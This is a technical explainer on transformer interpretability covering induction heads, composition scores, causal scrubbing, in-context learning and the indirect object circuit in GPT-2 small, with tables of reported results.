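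Q- and K-composition change where a head attends, and their effect passes through a softmax. V-composition instead moves information from one position to a second and then to a third, which amounts to a single longer move. Elhage and colleagues call the combined heads a virtual attention head. If the first and second heads have patterns A¹ and A² and OV matrices W_OV¹ and W_OV², the virtual head has the pattern A²A¹ and the OV matrix W_OV² W_OV¹. For example, two previous-token heads make a virtual head that reads from two tokens back.

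Another exercise in the Transformer Circuits Thread builds this case with a 16-dimensional residual stream and four-dimensional value vectors. The first head copies dimensions 0–3 of the previous token into dimensions 8–11 of the current one. The second head copies three other dimensions of the previous token, plus one that the first head wrote there. The product of the two OV matrices has a single non-zero entry, which corresponds to the dimension copied across two positions. Together, the heads copy seven dimensions from one token back and one from two tokens back.

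This sharing may explain why Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but not heads that attend two tokens back. They also expected virtual heads to suit small jobs that would waste a whole head, such as tracking whether a text is in the past tense. Expanding the logits of a model with two layers of 12 heads gives one direct path, 24 single heads and 144 virtual heads. With more layers, the number of pairs grows with the square of the depth.

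### Why one layer is not enough

The texts "A B C A" and "A C B A" contain the same tokens and end with the same one, but induction predicts B in the first and C in the second. A one-layer model without position information would give each token the same attention weight in both texts, so it would make the same prediction. Adding positions lets a head favour, say, the token at position 2, but that works only when the earlier A is at position 1. The head needs a key for B that shows whether an A came just before it, and B's key can't contain that information in a one-layer model.

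This argument is persuasive but incomplete. Competition for attention lets a one-layer model follow some rules that no sum of skip-trigrams can express, and perhaps enough heads could combine to perform induction as well. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, settled the matter for long texts. They proved that if a one-layer transformer solves the task on texts of n tokens, then

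hmp = Ω(n)

where h is the number of heads, m the number of dimensions in the embedding and p the number of bits of precision. The symbol Ω(n) means that the product must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. The result holds even for a vocabulary of three symbols and for any way of encoding positions.

The proof uses a puzzle from communication theory. Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob has a number i between 1 and k. Alice may send Bob one message, and Bob must then name the i-th bit of the string. Since Alice doesn't know i, the message must have at least k bits.

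A one-layer transformer that performed induction would let them solve this puzzle. Alice writes her bits in order in the even positions of a text, and Bob fills the odd positions. He writes "?" before the bit he wants and 0 before the others, then ends the text with another "?". If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the text is "0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?". Induction predicts the symbol that followed the earlier "?", which is 0, the bit Bob wants.

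At the final position, each head computes a weighted average of values over the whole text. In a one-layer model, each key and value depends only on one token and its position, so Alice can calculate her half of the average alone. For each head, she sends Bob the weighted average of her values, which has m numbers, and the logarithm of their total weight. Bob adds his half and runs the rest of the model. For h heads, the message has about C × hmp bits, where C is a constant. It must have at least k = (n − 1)/2 bits, so hmp must grow with n.

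The argument fails for two layers because the second-layer keys at Alice's positions would depend on Bob's tokens, so Alice couldn't calculate her half without them. Sanford and colleagues note that two layers can solve the task with a fixed number of heads and dimensions and precision that grows only logarithmically with n, provided the vocabulary is no larger than n. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) mentions a similar limit on one-layer transformers for recognising correctly nested brackets.

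The theorem describes how a one-layer model's size must grow with the length of the text, but it doesn't rule out induction in such a model at ordinary lengths. With 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16 bits of precision, hmp is 147,456, far more than the roughly 1,000 bits Alice must send for a text of 2,048 tokens. Evidence from training is more relevant to models of that size. Sanford and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Bietti and colleagues, who had difficulty training one-layer transformers on an induction task but succeeded with two layers.

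### An alternative that calculates with positions

Two layers can also perform induction by a different algorithm, which Elhage and colleagues call pointer arithmetic. In "A B C A", a first-layer head at the last A attends to the earlier A and copies its position, 1, into a spare part of the residual stream. A second-layer head adds one to that position and uses the result as its query, so it attends to position 2, which holds B.

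The exercises build this version in stages. If the model represents position n by the pair (cos αn, sin αn), multiplying the pair by the rotation matrix [cos α, −sin α; sin α, cos α] moves it forward one position. Finding the earlier A is harder, because the current A is most similar to itself. The first head therefore has eight query and key dimensions, four to reward similar content and four to penalise the current position, with a parameter β to balance them.

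Here the second head's query depends on an earlier head's output, so the circuit uses Q-composition. It also requires position information in the residual stream, so that value vectors can carry it between tokens. The models in the 2021 paper add positions only when they compute queries and keys, and the popular rotary method also keeps positions out of the stream. Such models can't copy a position directly, so the natural way for them to build an induction head is K-composition with a previous-token head.

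### The trained model

To find out which heads in a trained two-layer model work together, Elhage and colleagues calculated a score for every pair of a first-layer and a second-layer head. For K-composition the score is:

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

W_QK belongs to the second-layer head and W_OV to the first-layer head. The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high if the second-layer head's keys read from the directions the first-layer head writes to. The Q-composition score replaces W_QK with its transpose, and the V-composition score replaces it with the second-layer head's own OV matrix.

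The hand-built pair scores exactly zero for Q- and V-composition and 0.58 for K-composition. The K-composition score is below 1, even though the second head's keys read everything the first head writes, because the highest possible score falls as the heads use more dimensions. Two perfectly aligned heads that each use 64 dimensions with equal strength would score 0.125. Two unrelated matrices in a stream of 768 dimensions would score about 0.036, and Elhage and colleagues subtracted a baseline of this kind.

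The LessWrong post *formalizing composition* describes a stricter version by Nick Turner and Jack Strand. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches its main directions. Turner and Strand sort each matrix's singular values by size, multiply the two lists in pairs, and divide by the norm of the resulting list. The hand-built pair scores 1 on this version. Both scores depend only on weights, so they can't show whether the model uses the connection on ordinary text.

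In the original diagram of these scores, only K-composition stood out, and only with a single first-layer head. That head attended mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the one two back. The second-layer heads that read from it were the induction heads. Most of the other heads did not compose substantially, so Elhage and colleagues treated them as a larger collection of skip-trigram heads.

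On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, the induction heads attended to earlier parts of names such as "Dursley", which the tokeniser splits into several pieces. But a famous paragraph is weak evidence, because the model may have memorised it or may predict the next token from ordinary word statistics. Elhage and colleagues therefore drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. Grammar and bigram statistics could not help predict this text, yet the induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one.

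The attention patterns show what the heads do on this text but not how, since a pointer-arithmetic circuit would produce the same patterns. To find the mechanism, Elhage and colleagues returned to the weights. If their account is right, an induction head needs an OV circuit that copies tokens and a K-composition term that matches tokens with themselves. Both should have mostly positive eigenvalues, as in the test for copying heads. In the hand-built circuit, the matching term is 3I on the token slot, so its eigenvalues there are all 3. Elhage and colleagues plotted the trained heads by how positive each circuit's eigenvalues were, and all the induction heads fell in the extreme corner where both measures were high.

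They had first noticed these heads because of their strong K-composition, so they considered whether this check was circular. But a strong connection could just as well have had negative eigenvalues, and the selection did not favour heads that copy. Like the test for copying heads, this check guarantees matching or copying only on average.

The weak V-composition scores left open the possibility that many virtual heads, each negligible alone, matter together. One can't simply set a virtual head's output to zero, because it exists only in the expanded equations. Elhage and colleagues got round this by running the model several times and feeding saved outputs back in:

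| Run | What the heads add to the stream | Paths that reach the logits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Their normal outputs | All |
| 2 | Nothing | Direct path |
| 3 | The outputs they computed in run 2 | Direct path and single heads |
| 4 | The outputs they computed in run 3 | All, including virtual heads |

Runs 2 to 4 reuse the attention patterns from run 1. In run 2, each head computes its output from the token embeddings alone, because no other head has written anything. Adding those outputs in run 3 gives the effect of each head acting singly. The difference in loss between runs 3 and 4 is then the contribution of all the virtual heads together. (Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, so lower is better.)

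The virtual heads made only a small difference. Among single heads, those in the second layer seemed most worth examining. The first layer can still matter, because fixing the attention patterns preserves all the Q- and K-composition that produced them. For example, a previous-token head can add little to the logits directly but still be essential to induction heads.

This dependence also matters to the dispute over whether attention patterns explain a model's behavior. An induction head's pattern correctly shows which token it copied, but not why it chose that token, and the previous-token head's pattern doesn't show what that head is for. Gradients, another common way to measure a token's importance, can also miss the connection, because the A before B appears less important as the induction head's attention weight on B approaches 1. If that weight is w, a small change in the match score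 changes it by w(1 − w) times as much. In the hand-built circuit, this factor is 0.11 for a match score of 3 but only 0.00014 for a score of 10.

### A bug in the composition diagram

After publication, the team found an error in the software behind the diagram of composition scores. The library reordered long chains of matrix products for speed, such as those in the eigenvalue test for copying. The programmer had also applied this shortcut to the Frobenius norm, where it isn't valid. For example, if A is [0 1; 0 0] and B is [1 0; 0 0], AB is all zeros and has a norm of 0, while BA equals A and has a norm of 1.

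Chris Olah, who led the project, explained in a published correction that the faulty calculation had measured something narrower than composition, namely how much an induction head builds its query from the same subspace that the previous-token head moves data into. Induction circuits score highly on this measure, but other kinds of composition mostly do not show up, so the diagram had made the model look simpler than it was.

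The corrected diagram still shows strong K-composition between the induction heads and the previous-token head. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The correction affected no other diagram, so the evidence from random tokens and eigenvalues still holds, but the new diagram contradicts the claim that a single first-layer head accounts for all the composition. Nanda also says on AXRP that the paper's statement about K-composition with one head is probably wrong.

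The extra head is consistent with the 2021 paper, in which Elhage and colleagues presented the circuit with one previous-token head as the minimal way to build an induction head and reported that other two-layer models also match tokens further back. Nanda explains why this would help. If the headline "Red cat found in Berkeley" appears twice, the repeated "in" alone is weak evidence of what comes next, but the repeated "Red cat found in" makes "Berkeley" very likely. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers can represent induction heads that match any fixed number of preceding tokens.

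### Causal scrubbing

None of these tests measures how much of an induction head's contribution the simple account explains. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a method for measuring this. A researcher first states which connections in the model matter and what information each one carries. The algorithm then replaces internal values with values from other texts wherever the account implies that this should make no difference.

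Suppose the explanation being tested is that a component only checks whether the first number in its input is greater than 3. The algorithm may then replace the component's output for an input that begins with 5 with its output for one that begins with 8. If a component is irrelevant under the explanation, the replacement can come from any text. The algorithm makes all the permitted replacements at once, and if the explanation is correct, the model should perform as well as before. Redwood preferred these resample ablations to zero or mean ablation because they remove only the activations' connection to the correct answer.

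In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the Redwood team applied causal scrubbing to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They identified two induction heads in the second layer and one previous-token head in the first by looking at attention patterns. They measured the loss on web text, but only at tokens after which a simple induction rule usually improves on bigram statistics. They did not check whether induction gave the right answer in each case.

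The model's loss on these examples was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text. An account of the induction heads has to explain this gap of 0.053, and its score is the share of the gap that the model recovers. A score of 35 per cent, for instance, corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

The simple account is the hand-built circuit. It states that the induction heads' queries and values come only from token embeddings and that their keys come only from what the previous-token head copies from the token before. The team tested each of these claims alone and then all of them together, and did the same for a series of refinements:

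| Account | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads also contribute, with attention weights from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads keep their actual attention patterns | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
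| Three of those heads count as attending only to the current token, and the fourth no longer keeps its pattern | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| The previous-token head has typical and atypical cases | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

First-layer heads often attend to the current token and change its representation in a predictable way. The first refinement is that induction heads learn to read the changed version. The next refinement allows longer matches. For example, the tokeniser splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so when the model reaches "urs" for the second time, the "D" before it matches as well.

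Three of the first-layer heads posed a different problem. They tend to attend to every copy of the current token, so at the last "Democratic" in a text, one of them also attends to all the earlier ones. Averaged over many texts, this looks like diffuse attention across the whole sequence, and substituting a pattern from another text disrupts it. But a first-layer head reads only token embeddings, so attending to several copies of "Democratic" gives the same output as attending to one. Treating the three heads as if they always attended to the current token therefore lost little and made the account more specific.

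The last refinement deals with exceptions to the previous-token head's usual behaviour. In "I've", where the tokeniser turns the apostrophe into two tokens, the head skips them and attends from "ve" to "I". At full stops, it gives more attention than usual to the current token. The team used a short list of rules to sort positions into typical and atypical, and required any borrowed attention pattern to come from a position of the same type. They describe the rules as clearly incomplete, but adding them raised the overall score from 86 to 89 per cent.

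A higher percentage doesn't always mean a better explanation. An account on which everything matters permits no replacements, so it would recover 100 per cent and explain nothing. The rise from 35 to 89 per cent comes partly from better knowledge of the circuit and partly from letting more information through. The method also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and an account may score too well if it leaves out a component that normally works against the behaviour.

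The researchers came to doubt these numbers. A few months later, one of them commented on the main post that they had been wrong to think they knew what "loss explained" means. Buck Shlegeris, one of the post's listed authors, later reviewed it and judged its main contribution to be negative results about interpretability, which led Redwood Research to abandon that line of work within months. Nanda draws the milder conclusion that the strict induction circuit is correct and important but isn't all that the heads do. The separate tests give this view some support. The simple account did fairly well on keys and values, including the K-composition at the centre of the circuit, and its largest error was to assume that the query contains only the current token.

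## Induction heads in larger language models

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models without MLP layers. Three months later, many of the same researchers asked whether the finding carried over to ordinary language models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and removed single attention heads more than 50,000 times. They proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text in the input without any change to the weights, in large models.

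### Measuring in-context learning

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples of a task. After "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", for instance, the model should answer "late". Olsson and colleagues used a broader meaning that doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. Models predict tokens late in a text better than early ones, and the size of this improvement is their score:

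in-context learning score = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

They averaged the score over 10,000 texts. It is in nats because the loss uses the natural logarithm. A score of 0.4 nats means the probability of the correct token is typically about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as high at position 500 as at position 50.

Olsson and colleagues also needed a way to find induction heads without reading the weights, because they couldn't reverse-engineer models with MLP layers. They gave each model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). In small attention-only models, this test agreed well with measures based on the weights. The test doesn't specify a mechanism, however. In GPT-2, which adds positions to the residual stream, they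 saw evidence of induction heads that use pointer arithmetic.

### The phase change

In models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score rose abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and stayed there. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and predictions improved enough to produce a visible bump in the overall loss curve. The one-layer model formed no induction heads, had no bump in its loss curve and never developed much in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues call the transition a phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

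The changes in individual predictions are also consistent with induction heads. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at predicting the last piece of "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. They became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues point out that timing alone is weak evidence. The phase change might be when models learn to compose layers in general, with induction heads as only one result. They had just 14 or 15 snapshots of each larger model, so they could not date the changes precisely. The constant score may also hide later changes. The loss at token 50 keeps falling during training, and maintaining the same gap from a lower starting point may require new mechanisms.

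"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports the strange result that a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model have about the same in-context learning score. The larger model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, which the score does not count. Since large models are much better at few-shot tasks, the score must miss much of what people usually mean by in-context learning.

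### Smeared keys

To go beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that one layer would be enough for induction. Their "smeared key" models mix each position's key with the key of the position before it:

k′_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Here k_j is the ordinary key at position j, α is a number that each head learns, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In the text "A B C A", a head with σ(α) close to 0 gives B the key of the A before it. The last A then matches the position of B directly, without a previous-token head. (The limit that Sanford and colleagues proved for one-layer transformers doesn't apply here, because it assumes that each key depends on a single token.)

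With smeared keys, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This is stronger evidence than induction heads and in-context learning appearing at the same time in training. It shows that matching on the preceding token is enough to raise the in-context learning score, but larger models may also use other mechanisms.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with an added component that finds an earlier match and copies the token that followed it. In one test, the rest of the network contained 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, yet the modified models copied better. Training apparently produces induction heads because copying lowers the loss, and produces fewer of them when another component already does the copying.

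### Ablations and the strength of the evidence

Olsson and colleagues regarded their ablations as the strongest evidence. To isolate the information that one head passes towards the model's output, they set that head's output to zero but kept the attention patterns of all later heads fixed, as Elhage and colleagues had done in the two-layer model.

In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score, probably because the model became worse at ordinary prediction and so had more to gain from context. This is another reason to interpret the score cautiously.

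The results are harder to interpret in models with MLP layers, which can combine the outputs of several heads, so the effect of removing one head doesn't measure its share of the work. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their full-scale models because of the cost. They rated their best evidence for each claim as follows:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
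|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The case for large models therefore depended partly on extrapolation. Models of all sizes with more than one layer went through the same phase change, and Olsson and colleagues saw no sign that a different mechanism took over at some size. They also warned that larger models have more heads available for other kinds of composition, which might together contribute more than induction heads do.

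### Heads that do more than repeat text

Induction heads that only repeated exact phrases could hardly explain most in-context learning, so Olsson and colleagues looked for more flexible behaviour in their 13-billion-parameter model. They described three heads that pass the random-token test.

One induction head copies repeated text literally and had a copying score of 0.89. Another helps with translation. Given a sentence in English, then in French and German, it attends to the earlier word whose meaning should come next, even when the word order differs. Its copying score was only 0.20, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process its output further.

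The test of the third head used lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3". The number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon of a new line, the head gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the same type. Attention spread evenly across the four types would give about 25 per cent. For "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish", which is also a month and an animal, and not to "grey bird", which shares the word "bird" but is a different type.

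Olsson and colleagues suggest that these heads use the same algorithm on more abstract representations. If earlier layers give "temple" in English and French similar vectors, a head that matches and copies vectors will translate. The researchers couldn't confirm this from the weights. It is also unclear from three selected heads how much of the model's in-context learning works this way.

### Why induction heads form suddenly

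In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied the phase change in a two-layer attention-only model. Each input contained two labelled images of handwritten characters and then an unlabelled image of one of the same characters. The labels changed at random from input to input, so the model had to find the matching image and copy its label. For a long time the model guessed between the two labels. Then the loss fell quickly to almost zero as induction heads formed.

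To find the cause of the delay, Singh and colleagues held parts of the computation at their correct values throughout training, a method they call clamping. They concluded that three parts have to develop together: the previous-token head, the induction head's matching step and its copying step. When they clamped everything in the circuit except the matching step or the copying step, the unclamped step improved smoothly from the start.

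A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why the combination stalls. Suppose the circuit's output is the product abc, the target is 1 and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then changes a at the rate:

da/dt = (1 − abc) bc

If all three numbers start at 0.01, the rate is about 0.0001. If b and c are already 1 and only a is 0.01, the rate is 0.99, almost 10,000 times as fast. Each part learns very slowly until the other two have begun to work, and then all three improve together.

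This account also explains how the data affects when the phase change happens. More kinds of character delayed the matching step and more labels delayed the copying step, and either one postponed the phase change.

The same experiments exposed a problem with ablating one head at a time. The strongest of the eight second-layer heads could reach 98 per cent accuracy alone, but the others together did equally well without it. Removing any one of the weaker heads had almost no effect, though several could do much of the task by themselves. Larger models also have many redundant heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five strongest induction heads reduced a model's gain on repeated random text by between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent. The smallest reduction was in GPT-2 large, which has 720 heads. A weak effect from removing a few induction heads is therefore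 poor evidence that a model doesn't rely on induction.

### Function-vector heads

In the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", the answer "late" doesn't appear, so an induction head can't copy it. Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues suggested another mechanism. Some heads write a vector, called a function vector, that represents the task, such as "give the opposite". Adding this vector to a prompt without examples can make the model produce antonyms.

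In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To identify function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then inserted the average into prompts with shuffled example answers and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

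In seven models, the top 2 per cent of heads on the induction measure did not overlap with the top 2 per cent on the function-vector measure. In the others, the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the measures are correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly on the function-vector measure. Earlier ablations of induction heads had therefore also removed some function-vector heads.

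Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models above one billion parameters, few-shot accuracy then fell only about as much as when they removed random heads. Redundancy is a less likely explanation for this small drop than if they had removed only five per cent of all heads, because they removed up to 20 per cent. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The difference between the two effects grew with model size, and in the smallest model they were similar.

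On the 2022 score, induction heads instead mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. The results of *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* and the newer paper conflict partly because the two papers measure different things.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) helps explain the reversal. The damage from removing function-vector heads largely levels off after the first few tokens, whereas the damage from removing induction heads keeps growing with position. If a removal raises the loss equally at tokens 50 and 500, the two increases cancel and the score doesn't change.

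Function-vector heads also differ from one another. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) examined candidate heads in three openly published Pythia models and found that some work against the correct answer.

### Two mechanisms in one small model

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, reproduced both kinds of mechanism in two-layer transformers with MLP layers. They trained the models on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities.

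A model can predict a sequence generated by a Markov chain in two ways. It can find earlier occurrences of the current state and average what came next, which is a statistical form of induction and works on chains that were not in its training data. Or it can identify which training chain produced the sequence and use that chain's probabilities, which are stored in its weights.

For recognition, the first attention layer brings each state together with the one before it, and the first MLP layer turns the pair into a vector λ. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence so far:

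φ_n = (1/n) Σ λ(s_(i−1), s_i)

The second MLP layer combines φ_n, which Gibson and colleagues call a task vector, with the current state to predict the next state. When they copied φ_n from a run on one chain's sequence into a run on another chain's sequence, the model switched to the first chain's probabilities.

The first MLP layer is essential because λ has to be nonlinear. If λ were linear, averaging it over the pairs would show only how often each state occurs, not which state tends to follow which. Attention-only models have no MLP layer to compute λ, which may be one reason induction heads seemed so dominant in them.

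The number of training chains determined which mechanism the model ended up using. With fewer than about 94 chains, the model began to memorise them before an induction head could form. With more, an induction head formed first, but the model later replaced it with recognition if there were few enough chains to store. Gibson and colleagues estimate this upper limit at about 7,000 chains.

The lower threshold depends on how quickly the model learns one circuit relative to the other. When the researchers slowed the learning of previous-token attention, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by telling the model which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose tenfold. Natural language doesn't come from a fixed list of chains, so these numbers don't apply to it. But the experiment shows that the same architecture can learn from context in different ways, depending on its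 training data.

### Which part of the 2022 thesis survives

Models might still need induction heads early in training to develop few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt found some support for this in the Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, and many of them had scored highly as induction heads earlier. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn.

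Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by reducing the incentive to copy. They trained two one-billion-parameter models, one in the usual way and one with Hapax, a method named after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Hapax leaves a token out of the loss if that token and the one before it have already appeared as a pair in the text. It excluded 31.7 per cent of the training tokens from the loss.

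| Measure | Ordinary training | Hapax |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads with a prefix-matching score above 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Few-shot accuracy, ordinary prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Few-shot accuracy, answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The few-shot figures are averages over 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as translating a word. The Hapax model learned these tasks about as well as the ordinary one, without the phase change. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random hardly affected copying, so the smaller amount of training data doesn't explain the result. Hapax did not eliminate induction completely, but a stricter version that also excluded near-matches still learned many of the tasks. The accuracies are low. The main comparison uses one training run per method, though a comparison at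 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

The last two rows of the table also show where copying does help. On ordinary prompts, the correct answer is sometimes among the examples, and the conventionally trained model lost accuracy when Şahin and colleagues removed those cases. Its accuracy fell most on three tasks that involve whole sentences, from 39.2 to 4.7 per cent.

Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the 2022 score using only texts in which copying could predict neither token 50 nor token 500. The sudden jump in the ordinary model's score disappeared. The phase change therefore seems to mark when a model learns to reuse repeated text, not when in-context learning in general begins.

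The original thesis still holds for small attention-only models, by Olsson and colleagues' measure. In larger models, induction heads remain the best explanation of the phase change and of much of the benefit models get from longer text, but the evidence no longer supports treating them as the main mechanism of few-shot learning. They can still be essential when the prompt contains the pattern to continue. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with artificial token sequences. Removing all the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance and severely impaired a 3-billion-parameter model, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

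## Choosing the right name in GPT-2 small: the indirect object circuit

An induction head is a single mechanism that helps with many kinds of text. Explaining a complete behaviour of an ordinary language model requires finding every head that contributes to it and working out how those heads depend on one another. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) attempted this for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP. To their knowledge, it was the most detailed attempt yet to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from start to finish.

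The researchers chose a narrow task in which GPT-2 small should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". The test prompts came from 15 templates, filled with random places, objects and first names. The repeated name came first in the opening clause of some prompts and second in others.

The main measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts this difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The right name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time, but its average probability was only 49 per cent, because the model can also continue with words such as "the". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same model, presumably because it counts such continuations as errors. The logit difference measures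 only how the model chooses between the two names, so it doesn't capture how the model recognises that a name should come next.

A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 heads carry out these steps. They found the heads by working backwards from the logits, asking at each stage which earlier heads affected the ones already identified.

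### Path patching step by step

Ordinary activation patching can't fully answer that question, because a patched head may affect the output by many routes. Path patching isolates one route at a time. Each prompt has a partner with the same template but three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". The partner contains no repeated name, so it has no single correct answer. To test whether head A directly affects the query of a later head B, the experimenter does the following:

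1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original prompt again, but give head A its output from the three-name prompt and hold all the other heads at their original outputs. Let the MLP layers and layer normalisation recompute.
3. Record the query that head B would compute from this altered residual stream.
4. Run the model on the original prompt once more, replacing only head B's query with the recorded one, and let everything after it recompute.
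5. Compare the logit difference with that of the unaltered model.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks any route from A to B through a third head. If the logit difference drops sharply, B's query depends on something A wrote about the names. The same procedure works for B's keys and values, or for the final state of the residual stream to test whether A affects the logits directly. Routes through MLP layers still count as direct, because those layers are recomputed, not held fixed.

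### The seven classes of head

The table lists the heads in the order information passes through them. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

| Class | Heads | Reads from | Writes at | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | First "John" | The next token, "went" | Records that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | First "John" | Second "John" | Signals a repeated name and its position |
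| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | "went" | Second "John" | Signals the same thing by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Second "John" | Final "to" | Steers name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "Mary" | Final "to" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "Mary" | Final "to" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Various names | Final "to" | Mostly replaces name movers after an ablation |

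Each head in the circuit matters only at certain token positions. The circuit includes 1.1 per cent of the model's head-position pairs.

Two groups of heads detect that "John" is repeated. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", while induction heads attend to "went", the token after it. In ordinary text, an induction head would then raise the logit of "went". Here, later heads use its output to locate the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how this happens, and they describe their checks on both groups as incomplete. On repeated random tokens, heads 0.1 and 3.0 behaved clearly as duplicate-token heads, and 5.5 and 6.9 as induction heads. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have more diffuse attention patterns, so Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy" members of their classes.

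S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) carry the result to the end of the prompt. On average, about half of their attention from the final "to" goes to the second "John", and their output at "to" changes the queries of the name movers. When Wang and colleagues patched this path, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The heads could be passing on the name to avoid, its position, or both. To separate these, the researchers replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. Swapping "Mary" and the first "John", for instance, reverses the position signal but leaves the repeated name unchanged. The resulting logit differences were:

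| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these numbers with an average error of 7 per cent of the original logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 N

P is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one. N is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. Putting extra text in front of the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged, at 3.57, which suggests that the signal encodes the distance between the two Johns rather than their absolute positions.

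The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacing their outputs with those from prompts with altered positions caused at least 88 per cent of the drop that patching the S-inhibition heads had caused. Using outputs from prompts that changed the name but kept the positions caused less than 8 per cent of that drop.

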